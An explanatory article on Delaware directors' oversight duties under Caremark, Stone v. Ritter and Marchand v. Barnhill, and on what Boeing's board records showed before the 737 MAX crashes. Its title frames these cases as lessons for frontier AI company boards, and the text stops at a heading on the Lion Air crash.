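# Boeing 737 MAX board records and director liability for failed oversight: what the cases imply for frontier AI boards

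## How shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company (1996–2018)

In American corporate law, shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. In the best-known recent case, a Delaware judge ruled in September 2021 that shareholders could pursue Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. The judge relied heavily on what the board's own records contained and left out. The ruling came before trial, when the judge had to assume that the shareholders' well-pleaded facts were true. The parties then settled, so no court has found a Boeing director liable. Some developers of the most capable AI models are also Delaware companies, and their directors are subject to the same law. The main rules on director oversight come from two older cases unrelated to safety, one about payments to doctors and the other about unfiled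 reports at a bank.

### Boards, minutes and Delaware

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In a large company, it nearly always directs others. Chancellor William Allen observed in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that the board itself has to approve only the most significant steps, such as mergers or the choice and pay of the chief executive. Employees make most other decisions without any director hearing of them.

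Before a board meeting, directors receive board materials (the agenda, slide decks, reports and memos). The minutes are the official written record of what the board or one of its committees discussed and decided at a meeting. Delaware law requires every Delaware corporation to give one officer the duty of recording the proceedings of meetings (*Delaware § 142*, 2026, reprinted by Counsel Stack).

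An American company chooses which state's corporate law will govern it, wherever its offices are. Most of the largest choose Delaware. The Delaware Department of State's *Secretary of State Releases 2011 Corporations Annual Report* (2012) put the state's share of the Fortune 500 at 63 percent, and the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report* puts it at over two-thirds. State officials credit a flexible statute and the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges have written most of modern American corporate case law. The state has a financial interest in promoting these advantages, since the division took in about $2 billion in fiscal 2025. Appeals from the Court of Chancery go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

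### Suing on the company's behalf

When directors' neglect costs a company money, the claim against them belongs to the company. A shareholder can bring that claim on the company's behalf in a lawsuit called a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company, and under Rule 23.1 of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the parties cannot settle without a judge's approval.

The board normally decides whether the company should sue anyone. So the shareholder must either make a "demand", asking the board to sue, and then show that it wrongfully refused, or show "demand futility", meaning that a majority of the board could not fairly decide the question. Shareholders often skip the demand because, as Chief Justice Veasey noted in *Rales v. Blasband* (1993), anyone who makes one concedes that most of the board is independent enough to answer it.

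*Rales* set the test for suits that don't challenge a board decision, as suits over neglect usually don't. The court asks whether specific facts create a reasonable doubt that the directors in office when the shareholder sued could have used independent and disinterested judgment about suing. In practice, judges assess each director in turn. In *Rales*, two directors of Danaher, the brothers Steven and Mitchell Rales, had allegedly steered another company into junk bonds that lost at least $14 million. They and a third Danaher director had sat on that company's board, so all three had money at stake. Danaher's chief executive, also a director, earned about $1 million a year in a job over which the brothers had considerable influence, and another director earned about $300,000 running a business they controlled. Because there was reasonable doubt about five of Danaher's eight directors, the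 court excused the demand.

Complaints about oversight rarely come with facts like those. Veasey added in a footnote that a failure to oversee subordinates does not automatically excuse demand, and that the shareholder must still explain why this board cannot consider the matter. Usually the only available explanation is that the directors might have to pay damages themselves. The likelihood of that must be "substantial", so the shareholder must make a strong case on the merits before the suit can even proceed.

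The shareholder must also plead with particularity. At the pleading stage, a court accepts well-pleaded facts as true but gives no weight to conclusions such as "the board ignored the risk." The complaint therefore needs specific facts, such as which directors received which report, on what date, and what they did next. The shareholder must gather these facts without discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, because discovery comes only if the complaint survives.

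A company's charter can also limit its directors' liability. Directors owe a duty of care, which is roughly to inform themselves and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, which is to act for the company's benefit rather than their own. In 1986, after a crisis in the market for directors' liability insurance, Delaware's legislature added Section 102(b)(7) to the state's *General Corporation Law*. It lets companies adopt exculpation clauses, which are charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. These clauses cannot cover disloyalty, acts not in good faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* reports that they have become "ubiquitous".

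The clause limits damages, and it also blocks suits over carelessness at the first step. Because directors cannot owe damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, alleging it does not show a substantial likelihood of liability. The board therefore remains fit to consider a demand, and the suit fails. The shareholder needs a claim of bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly disregarded their duty.

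### Caremark (1996)

Caremark International was an Illinois health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Much of its revenue came from insurers and from the government health programs Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law forbids health care providers to pay for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients. Caremark had consulting agreements and research grants with doctors, some of whom also prescribed its products. These contracts were not illegal in themselves, but they raised an obvious possibility of kickbacks. Federal investigators began looking into them in August 1991.

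On August 4, 1994, a grand jury in Minnesota indicted Caremark, alleging that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone that the company marketed. The first shareholder complaint against the directors is dated the next day. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to one felony, mail fraud, and paid a total of about $250 million to governments and private parties.

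The two sides settled before trial, so Allen had only to decide whether the terms were fair to the company. The directors paid nothing. The plaintiffs had initially wanted directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but they gave up that demand in negotiation. The final terms were mostly procedural, including a four-member compliance committee of the board that would meet at least four times a year. To decide whether these terms were a fair exchange for dropping the claims, Allen had to estimate what the claims were worth, which required him to say what oversight directors owed the company.

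Allen had to deal with a 1963 precedent, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. He read this narrowly, reasoning that directors may assume employees are honest but cannot supervise a company without timely information about it. He pointed out that the same court had recently taken the board's role more seriously, especially in takeover cases, and that federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 gave companies strong incentives to detect and report their own violations. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate information and reporting system.

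Allen left the level of detail in the reporting system to directors' business judgment and accepted that no system catches everything. A director who did not know of the wrongdoing is liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure" to try to set up a reasonable reporting system. Allen called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. He thought this difficulty was probably good for shareholders because it would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

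In the case that gave Caremark claims their name, the directors easily passed this test. Caremark had a written guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers usually reviewed every year. Its outside auditor had reported no material weakness in its controls, and experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though contestable. Allen found the claims "extremely weak" and held no one liable. He approved the settlement, with $816,000 in fees for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

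In Caremark, Allen had described oversight as part of the duty of care, which is what exculpation clauses cover, and he noted that such a clause might apply. The Court of Chancery had already dismissed a similar claim against directors of Baxter, Caremark's former parent, partly because Baxter's charter contained one. By that reasoning, shareholders at most large companies might have been unable to recover damages from directors who breached the new duty.

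### Stone v. Ritter (2006)

The Delaware Supreme Court closed the gap ten years later, in a case involving AmSouth, an Alabama bank with about 600 branches. Two swindlers had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme on more than forty investors, and bank employees failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004. Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. They conceded that no red flags had reached the board, a red flag in these cases being information that puts directors on notice of wrongdoing or specific impending harm. But they argued that the directors had never set up the controls that would have produced one.

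Writing for the court, Justice Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, approved Allen's standard and put it in the form that courts have used since. Directors face oversight liability in either of two situations:

- **Prong one:** they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Prong two:** they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so cut themselves off from learning of problems.

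Under both prongs, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Prong two claims generally depend on red flags, because a warning that directors received and knowingly ignored is the most direct evidence of a conscious failure.

Holland also placed oversight failures of this kind under the duty of loyalty. He wrote that a director who knowingly neglects a duty acts in bad faith, and that a director acting in bad faith is disloyal to the company even without seeking personal profit. Exculpation clauses cannot shield directors from liability for breaching the duty of loyalty, so a successful Caremark claim could now cost them their own money. To succeed, however, shareholders had to prove something close to a guilty mind.

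The suit against AmSouth's directors failed because the bank had a reporting system that reached the board. The plaintiffs had incorporated into their own complaint a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which described a compliance department of nineteen people, quarterly oversight by a board committee and annual presentations to the full board for five years. The Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau had found that the program "lacked adequate board and management oversight", but Holland faulted the plaintiffs for trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

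### Getting the records before suing

A shareholder who must plead in detail what directors knew, without discovery, needs to see the company's records first. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders formally request to inspect those records, which is called a Section 220 demand. If the company refuses, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

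Few plaintiffs at first used their right to inspect company records. In *Rales*, Veasey called this surprising and blamed an "unseemly race to the court house", in which the first lawyer to file hoped to lead the case. He said the race produced many superficial complaints that could not survive. His court kept urging shareholders to use the "tools at hand". Inspection demands had become common by 2006, when Holland wrote the opinion in *Seinfeld v. Verizon Communications, Inc.*, six weeks before *Stone*.

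Before the legislature narrowed the right to inspect company records in 2025, a shareholder had to show that their purpose was proper, that they had a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and that the records were necessary to the purpose. A purpose was proper if it was reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder, and investigating mismanagement qualified.

The plaintiff in *Seinfeld* failed to show a credible basis for suspecting mismanagement. He thought $205 million over three years was too much for Verizon to pay three executives, but he admitted under questioning that he had no facts pointing to mismanagement. Holland refused to open the books on suspicion alone, which he said would license "fishing expeditions". But he also called the credible-basis standard the lowest possible burden of proof. A shareholder could meet it with documents, testimony or even logic,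 and did not have to prove that anything wrong had happened. A public disaster or a government investigation usually gave a plaintiff plenty of evidence. When shareholders of the opioid distributor AmerisourceBergen asked for records in 2019, they could point to investigations and lawsuits across most of the country. The company rejected the request outright and lost. In *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund*, Traynor (2020) added that shareholders need not say in advance what they will do with the records.

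Most courts started by giving shareholders formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). Shareholders could get emails later if they showed a need for them. Perkins Coie (2025), a law firm, also says courts allowed emails when the board-level documents were not enough. The minutes were therefore often the main evidence of what a board had done.

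Such evidence could help either side. AmSouth's shareholders also used Section 220, and the papers they received included an anti-money-laundering policy that the board had adopted four months before the bank learned it was under investigation. Plaintiffs could not safely quote only the damaging documents, because Delaware courts let a company require, as a condition of inspection, that everything it handed over be treated as part of any later complaint. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists this practice among the rules that the 2025 amendment wrote into the statute.

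### Why the claims almost always failed

Even when they had the records, plaintiffs before 2019 almost always lost, usually on a motion to dismiss. Prong one required them to show a nearly total absence of oversight, and a company large enough to attract such a suit nearly always has a compliance officer, an audit committee and some policies. After *Stone*, a board that had tried to set up a compliance program could defeat the claim even if the program had plainly failed.

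Prong two depended on warnings reaching the directors, and in a badly run company warnings often don't. The Court of Chancery had described AmSouth as a case where "information was not reaching the board because of ineffective internal controls". Weak reporting, short of utter failure, could therefore protect directors, because they could not knowingly ignore warnings they never received. The size of the loss, whether $50 million or $250 million, made no difference by itself.

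Corporate lawyers read the cases the same way at the time. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, a memo on *Stone*, approved of the "very heavy burden" on shareholders. Morris James, in *Supreme Court Interprets The "Duty" To Act In Good Faith*, warned that a complaint that alleged no red flags had a good chance of dismissal. Allen had hoped that a demanding test would still push directors to do their duty. It probably did little to push them while a compliance program on paper was usually enough to end the case. But in both *Caremark* and *Stone*, the documents showed that the board had received reports on the same area of law that employees had violated. The Delaware Supreme Court faced a different record in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, where the board's minutes had no trace of the company's central risk.

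## Marchand v. Barnhill: silent minutes become evidence (2019–2020)

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker incorporated in Delaware, recalled all its products in April 2015. Eight people had fallen ill from listeria bacteria in its ice cream, and three of them died. The company shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it took money from an outside investor on terms that diluted existing shareholders. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained board records with a Section 220 demand, then brought a derivative suit against the directors and two executives. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. The full Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). The facts in the opinion come from Marchand's complaint and the company records submitted with it, and had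 not been tested at trial.

### What managers knew and what the minutes contained

Inspectors found problems at Blue Bell's plants for years before the outbreak. In July 2009 the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant. It reported this to the chief executive, Paul Kruse, who assured the agency that the company took condensation seriously. Ten months later the FDA returned, found another drip and cited ten violations, including a spider and its web near the ingredients. Inspectors recorded similar faults at the Alabama and Oklahoma plants between 2010 and 2014.

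By then Blue Bell's tests were finding listeria, with five positive results in 2013 and ten in 2014. Some were from consecutive samples tested by an outside laboratory, which suggested that cleaning wasn't removing the bacteria. Managers received these results, but the minutes of board meetings from that period contain very little about them.

| Board meeting | What managers had been learning | What the minutes contain |
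|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2014 | The outside laboratory had reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant twice in nine days | Nothing on listeria |
| April 29, 2014 | April brought more positive listeria tests, and three counts of coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and "a good report" from Texas's environmental regulator |
| September 30, 2014 | Positive listeria tests had continued through the year | A statement that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well" |
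| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had told the company six days earlier that its samples contained listeria | Nothing on listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | A report that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors on the recall |
| March 25, 2015 | Health authorities suspected a link between the ice cream and infections in Kansas | A resolution supporting Kruse, management and employees |

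The line about the sanitation audit was the only mention of food safety in the minutes before the recall. Even after the recall began, the board left the response to management and did not hold a series of emergency meetings.

### Why the claim failed and then succeeded

The Court of Chancery had concluded that Blue Bell had a reporting system. The company had a sanitation manual and written procedures for customer complaints. It paid an outside laboratory and an auditor to check for contamination, and Marchand had not alleged that it lacked any monitoring that food law required. Kruse and Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, also reported regularly to the board on operations. The trial judge thought Marchand was really attacking "the effectiveness of monitoring and reporting controls in particular instances", which was not enough under *Stone v. Ritter*.

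Strine kept the distinction between having a system and having one that works, and said he was not judging effectiveness after the fact. But he disagreed that the manual, the laboratory tests and the complaint procedures were enough, because they all operated below the board. Caremark, he wrote, requires directors to make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting at board level, though they have wide discretion over its design. Marchand had alleged facts from which a court could infer that Blue Bell's directors had set up no such system for food safety.

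The directors answered that the law already required safety controls, that government inspectors visited regularly and that management got the results. Strine replied that routine food regulations are not usually aimed at boards. Complying with them showed, at best, that managers were nominally following standard rules, not that anyone had arranged for the directors to hear about failed inspections or positive samples. The argument could also hurt the defendants, because the more reports regulators sent to Kruse, the stranger it looked that none had reached the board.

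They also pointed out that managers regularly discussed "operational issues" with them. Strine thought this was true of nearly every board meeting at every company, and that if it were enough, Caremark would be "a chimera". Directors had usually won earlier cases because the shareholders had to concede that the board had something more specific, such as a relevant committee, a rule requiring reports on the risk in question, or outside monitors. He cited a 2015 suit over General Motors cars in which customers had died. The shareholders lost because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and they could argue only that it should have been better. The deaths at Blue Bell were therefore not enough by themselves to support Marchand's claim.

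A board cannot build a reporting system for every risk, so Strine also had to indicate which risks need one. He referred to a company's "central compliance risks". Blue Bell essentially made a single product and could survive only if customers trusted that product to be safe, so food safety was "essential and mission critical". That phrase appears once in the opinion, without a definition or a test for companies that sell many things. Judges have since used the phrase for a risk so central to the business that the board itself must monitor it.

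The court also revived Marchand's separate claim against Kruse and Bridges. He had to show that directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes could not fairly decide whether to sue the two men, and the Court of Chancery had found only seven such votes. Strine added an eighth, that of W.J. Rankin, a retired chief financial officer who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his rise to the Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign to name a college building after him.

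The ruling entitled Marchand to discovery and sent the case back to the Court of Chancery. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had breached their duties.

### The six deficiencies

Strine listed six facts that Marchand had fairly alleged from the company's records. Most were based at least partly on the minutes, but only the lack of regular discussion was based on the minutes alone.

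1. No board committee addressed food safety. A committee would normally leave a charter or a resolution as well as minutes, so the evidence here was its absence from the records as a whole.
2. No regular process required managers to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports. The records contained no such rule, and the long run of test results that never reached the board suggested that nobody expected one.
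3. No schedule had the board consider key food safety risks at set intervals, such as every quarter. The minutes supported this because the subject never came up regularly, but a written calendar could have refuted it.
4. Managers received reports containing red flags, or at least yellow ones, in the period before the deaths, and the minutes had no sign that they passed them on. Inspection findings and laboratory results established what managers had received. The minutes were the evidence of what the board had not.
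5. Managers gave the board some favorable news about food safety but withheld important reports that pointed the other way. The minutes contained the good news, and the bad news came from other documents.
6. Nothing in the board's meetings suggested any regular discussion of food safety. **This rested on the minutes alone.**

The judge in the Boeing case later used much the same list, also before trial. The whole list is stronger evidence than any single omission, because a careless secretary could explain the gap in the minutes but not the lack of a committee or a reporting rule. A board with a food safety committee and very short minutes would have been in a much better position than Blue Bell's.

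### Clovis and Chou extend the ruling to drug companies

In October 2019, Judge Slights, who had dismissed the Blue Bell suit the year before, applied *Marchand* to a company with no products on the market in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. His ruling was the first since *Marchand* to let a Caremark claim past the pleading stage, according to *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019).

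Clovis was relying on a lung cancer drug in clinical trials. According to the shareholders, the trial's rules counted a tumor as having shrunk only if a later scan confirmed it. The company told investors that about 60 percent of patients had responded. In November 2015 it disclosed that the confirmed response rate was as low as 28 to 34 percent, and its shares immediately lost 70 percent of their value, more than $1 billion.

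Slights doubted that the shareholders could prove prong one, the claim that a board had no reporting system. A Clovis board committee was responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA requirements, and the full board reviewed trial data at every meeting. But prong two, the claim that directors knowingly ignored a warning, survived because of the board's slides. One labelled the response rate "Unconfirmed", and another showed the drug's mixed figure beside a competitor's confirmed one. Because the directors had long experience in medicine and biotechnology, Slights inferred that they understood the difference and still let the company publish the inflated number. He left for later a dispute over what the drug trial's rules required. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to prove the directors had caused the loss, since the drug may not have worked.

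In *Clovis*, Slights separated ordinary business risk from the risk of breaking the law, and thought courts should be slower to blame directors for the first. But he wrote that when outside regulations govern a company's mission critical operations, the board's oversight "must be more rigorously exercised".

Blue Bell and Clovis each depended on a single product, but the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had a more complex business. Its shareholders sued in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* (Glasscock, 2020). One of the company's subsidiaries bought single-dose vials of cancer drugs, pooled the small surplus that manufacturers put in each vial, and sold it in extra syringes. According to the complaint, workers found foreign particles in more than 32,000 syringes between 2007 and 2013, and filtered out the visible ones before selling the drug. The subsidiary sent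 82 of more than nine million syringes for outside sterility testing. The subsidiary's parent division pleaded guilty to a federal crime in 2017 and paid $260 million, then agreed to pay $625 million to resolve civil claims.

The syringe business was a small part of AmerisourceBergen, as the defendants pointed out. Glasscock still held that drug safety law was mission critical, because it governed the company's central business of distributing medicines. He found the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags. One was a 2008 summary of a law firm's review, from which the audit committee learned that the division was poorly integrated into the company's compliance program. Another was a whistleblower suit by Michael Mullen, a former executive of the division. The directors had signed an annual filing that disclosed Mullen's suit, so Glasscock could infer that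 they knew about it.

Glasscock did reject one of the alleged red flags. In 2006 the board had approved money to expand the syringe plant without discussing compliance, and the shareholders argued that this omission should have alerted the directors. Glasscock answered that a failure to ask questions might help show that a board had no reporting system, but it could not be a red flag, because the directors had received no information to ignore.

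### From a missing document to a missing discussion

Both *Marchand* and *Chou* depend on inferring from a missing record that an event did not happen. Suppose shareholders want to know whether an audit committee ever received a report on a subsidiary's safety, so they use Section 220 to request the committee's minutes and materials. The company produces documents and confirms that they are complete, but they include no safety report. If the company would reasonably be expected to have such a document had the committee received a report, the court may infer that the document does not exist, and therefore that the committee never received a report.

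The inference rests partly on incentives. In a 2007 case about stock options at Tyson Foods, Chancellor William Chandler explained that a company is more likely to produce documents that clear its directors than to hide them. In *Chou*, the inference also had a firmer procedural basis, because a court order required AmerisourceBergen's lawyers to certify, after a reasonable investigation, that they had produced every required document except those listed as legally privileged. Glasscock held that, given this certificate, shareholders were entitled to infer from the absence of a document the company should have had that the event it would have recorded had not happened.

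The defendants tried to fill one gap by pointing to the minutes of the February 2008 meeting, where a compliance officer had described "efforts" to increase oversight of the division. But the company produced nothing to show what those efforts were or whether they dealt with drug safety. Glasscock declined to assume that they did, so the vague entry helped the directors little more than having no entry would have.

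The inference weakens when the request is narrow or the company withholds documents as privileged. Mullen's detailed written account of the syringe business was missing from the production for that reason, so its absence did not show whether it existed. Shareholders can sometimes check why a document is missing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that in a separate dispute over AmerisourceBergen's opioid business, a judge ordered the company to produce its formal board materials and let the shareholders question a company witness under oath about what records existed and how the company kept them. Such testimony can establish whether a missing document was never written or never searched for.

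At the pleading stage the rule favors shareholders, because missing documents count against the directors, while helpful ones may not get the case dismissed. Slights explained in a footnote to *Clovis* that papers "hand selected by the company" may not be all the evidence, and that defendants cannot use them to rewrite a well-pleaded complaint.

### When silence is good evidence

A topic's absence from minutes is evidence that the board didn't discuss it only if the secretary would have recorded such a discussion. Blue Bell's minutes were fairly strong evidence by that test. They included a favorable report from an environmental regulator and a one-line comment on a sanitation audit, so the secretary did record small items of roughly this kind. The minutes omitted listeria through more than a year of meetings, then mentioned it, at least indirectly, once a recall had made the problem public.

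A secretary might instead have recorded the good news and left out the bad, on purpose or by habit. The minutes alone cannot rule this out, but it is less likely because nothing in the records suggests that the directors asked for follow-up tests, a plan or another meeting, as they probably would have if they had just heard about repeated listeria results.

The minutes in *Chou* are harder to interpret. In 2012 federal agents searched the syringe plant, and prosecutors sent the division a subpoena. Neither event appears in the minutes or materials of the board or its audit committee. But that November the directors signed an annual filing that disclosed the subpoena, so they presumably knew about it. The omission was therefore poor evidence of what the directors knew, though it was some evidence that they had not formally discussed the subpoena.

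The board also met on November 15, 2012. The minutes contain two sentences on the syringes, recording that the chief executive reported on a possible news article and that the board discussed the article and "developments in this area". Glasscock concluded that the directors had apparently talked about the article without discussing the compliance problems behind it. He could draw that inference in the shareholders' favor, but the minutes were a weak basis for a finding of fact, because "developments in this area" could mean either a change in the press coverage or an hour-long discussion of the federal investigation.

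Later events in the case gave some reason for caution. Soon after the 2020 ruling, AmerisourceBergen's board formed a special litigation committee, which lets a board hand the decision about a derivative suit to directors not implicated in it. Its only member, Dennis Nally, issued his report in September 2021 and asked the court to end the case, according to the shareholders' lawyers at Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann. A case summary on the legal research service Midpage describes a seven-month investigation with 77 interviews and a 365-page report, which concluded that the board had adequate compliance systems and had responded to the alleged red flags.

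The Delaware Court of Chancery granted Nally's request in November 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal the following September in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc* (Traynor, 2024). (AmerisourceBergen had by then renamed itself Cencora.) Nally was not a neutral fact-finder, since he was a one-person committee chosen by the board whose members the shareholders were suing, and the court reviewed his work instead of holding a trial. But he could interview the people involved, while the shareholders had only the records the company gave them. Glasscock, the judge who accepted Nally's conclusions as reasonable, had inferred from those records three years earlier that the directors ignored the warnings.

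## What Boeing's board records showed, 2011–2019

Two public pension funds, Colorado's Fire and Police Pension Association and the New York State Common Retirement Fund, led the shareholder suit over the 737 MAX. Before filing their complaint, they made a Section 220 demand, and Boeing gave them more than 44,100 documents totaling over 630,000 pages. According to their *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020), they received minutes and board materials from meetings related to the 737 MAX between 2010 and 2019, papers that Boeing had given Congress, and emails from three executives. Because Boeing produced so much, a gap in the records is less likely to be the result of a narrow search. But the request might not have covered discussions of other Boeing airplanes, and directors' phone calls left no records to produce.

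Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn took the facts in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) from the funds' amended complaint and its attached documents. She was ruling at the pleading stage, before any witness had testified. She also inferred, as Glasscock had in *Chou*, that evidence helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing had produced. Three days after the ruling, the directors' lawyers asked her to clarify that she had made no findings of fact, and said the full record would show "extensive and good faith oversight" of safety (Abrams and Shindel, 2021, *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*). The case settled before trial, so no court tested either account or found a Boeing director liable.

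### Five committees, none for airplane safety

From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees: Audit; Finance; Compensation; Special Programs; and Governance, Organization and Nominating. None of their written charters mentioned airplane safety. This omission is firmer evidence than a gap in minutes, because a charter sets out a committee's duties in advance and doesn't depend on what a secretary chose to write down.

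Product safety would naturally have fallen to the Audit Committee, whose charter covered risk and legal compliance in general. Each year the committee reviewed the company's top risks, which business units reported through a process called Enterprise Risk Visibility, and passed them to the full board. According to Zurn, those materials dealt mainly with production and finance. The audit plan of February 2011, for example, covered whether factories and suppliers were ready to build faster. The committee did not discuss product safety in the design or production of the 737 MAX, or ask for a presentation on it.

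Zurn saw no substantive discussion in the full board's papers of the safety of people flying in Boeing's airplanes. Directors heard presentations on "Environment, Health & Safety" and on a workplace program called Go4Zero, and they sometimes discussed safety on the production line, but these all concerned the safety of workers. The chief executive's monthly report to directors summarized the business and compared Boeing with its competitors. Managers' presentations also touched on airplane safety crises, mostly for their effect on the business.

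Few of the directors could have filled this gap from their own knowledge, so the board depended on what managers sent it. The board included a former White House chief of staff, a former trade representative, and current or former heads of insurance, drug, telephone and electricity companies. Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, but the pension funds alleged that directors generally had no experience relevant to making aircraft.

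The funds contrasted Boeing with Southwest Airlines and JetBlue, whose boards had both set up safety committees in 2009. The comparison is loose because airlines operate airplanes while Boeing builds them, but it suggests that board safety committees were familiar in aviation before the 737 MAX existed. The funds also quoted John Biggs, a director who retired in 2011, as saying that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Biggs could speak only for the years before he left, but the charters did not change on this point until 2019.

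### The 2011 decision

In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a fuel-efficient airliner that quickly took sales from Boeing's 737, last updated in the late 1990s. Boeing could design a new airplane, which might take a decade, or fit the 737 with larger, more efficient engines in about six years. At a board meeting in June 2011, Jim Albaugh, the head of the commercial airplane division, argued for new engines, citing fuel savings, investment costs and a faster schedule.

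The board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. According to the minutes, the aims included "maintaining market share and a competitive advantage" over the Airbus model, increasing value for customers, making investment in larger airplanes possible, and "reducing risk." The minutes don't specify which risk. The phrase probably meant business risk, since it appears in a sentence about strategy, between mentions of a competitor and an investment plan, but a defendant at trial could have argued that it meant more than that.

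Three people who attended the August meeting said that no director asked what larger engines would mean for safety. Directors did ask about engine options, staffing, schedule delays, and penalties in customer contracts. This account is more detailed and more damaging than the minutes, but it rests on memory. A trial would have let the directors' lawyers question those three people and call other attendees as witnesses.

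The board also gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority over the airplane's final specifications, so he did not have to bring the design back for approval. Large companies routinely delegate this way, and directors could not have been expected to review flight-control software line by line. But at Boeing the delegation meant that no later vote would prompt the board to ask about the design, and no committee or reporting rule did so instead.

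### Trouble with other airplanes, 2013–2015

Boeing had safety problems with two other models while it was developing the 737 MAX. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, grounded the 787 Dreamliner after battery fires. The FAA had not grounded an entire class of airplane since 1979. The board's Audit Committee met on January 28 but did not discuss the Dreamliner. Directors asked about the batteries at other meetings, as the pension funds conceded, but the board did not set up a new way to monitor safety.

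In July 2013 a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco, killing three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pilots did not fully understand the system that controlled engine thrust, partly because Boeing's manuals did not explain it well. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million to settle thirteen pending or possible enforcement cases, with up to $24 million more due if it failed to improve its compliance over five years.

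These events were public and some reached the board, so directors had reason to think about airplane safety well before 2018. None concerned the 737 MAX. The 777 report is the closest parallel, since it dealt with an automated system that pilots could not understand from the manuals.

### MCAS and what stayed below the board

The 737 MAX's larger engines sat differently on the wings, which made the airplane tend to pitch up in flight. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the oncoming air. After changes in 2016, one false reading from that sensor could trigger MCAS, which could then push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing's pilot manuals did not substantively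 describe MCAS.

Some engineers saw the weakness. In 2013 a group proposed a feature from the Dreamliner that would have detected false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked in writing whether the airplane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing found in its safety analysis that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four. This evidence comes from engineering documents and emails, and none of it appears in the board papers that Zurn described.

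Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but no directors sat on it. Employees who suspected a safety problem could write a report, which they or a supervisor would then present to the Safety Review Board. It decided whether the matter counted as a "Safety Issue." Its work stayed with middle managers, such as the chief pilot and the engineers in charge of projects, and it had no procedure for reporting to the directors. The pension funds alleged that the directors did not learn it existed until 2019, after the grounding.

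Complaints from the factory did not reach the directors either. By the summer of 2018 the 737 MAX was Boeing's fastest-selling airplane ever, and the company was delivering about 39 a month against a target of 57. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 program that his "internal warning bells" were going off. He described exhausted workers skipping established procedures under schedule pressure, and recommended stopping the production line. When the two met, Pierson said he had seen military operations shut down for less. The program head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization," and Pierson retired soon afterward.

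Pierson's letter is strong evidence that serious complaints had no route to the board. It is weaker evidence that such a route would have prevented the crashes, because his complaints concerned airplane assembly and MCAS had a design fault. The engineers' questions about the sensor were the most important warnings, and they would have needed their own channel to the board.

The directors could not safely rely on the FAA to catch what they missed. The agency let Boeing employees certify much of the company's work under a delegation program, and the funds alleged that by 2018 it had delegated more than 95 percent of this authority. The Transportation Department's inspector general had reported in 2012 that the FAA was too close to Boeing. The funds found no sign in the records that the board took notice.

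### After the Lion Air crash

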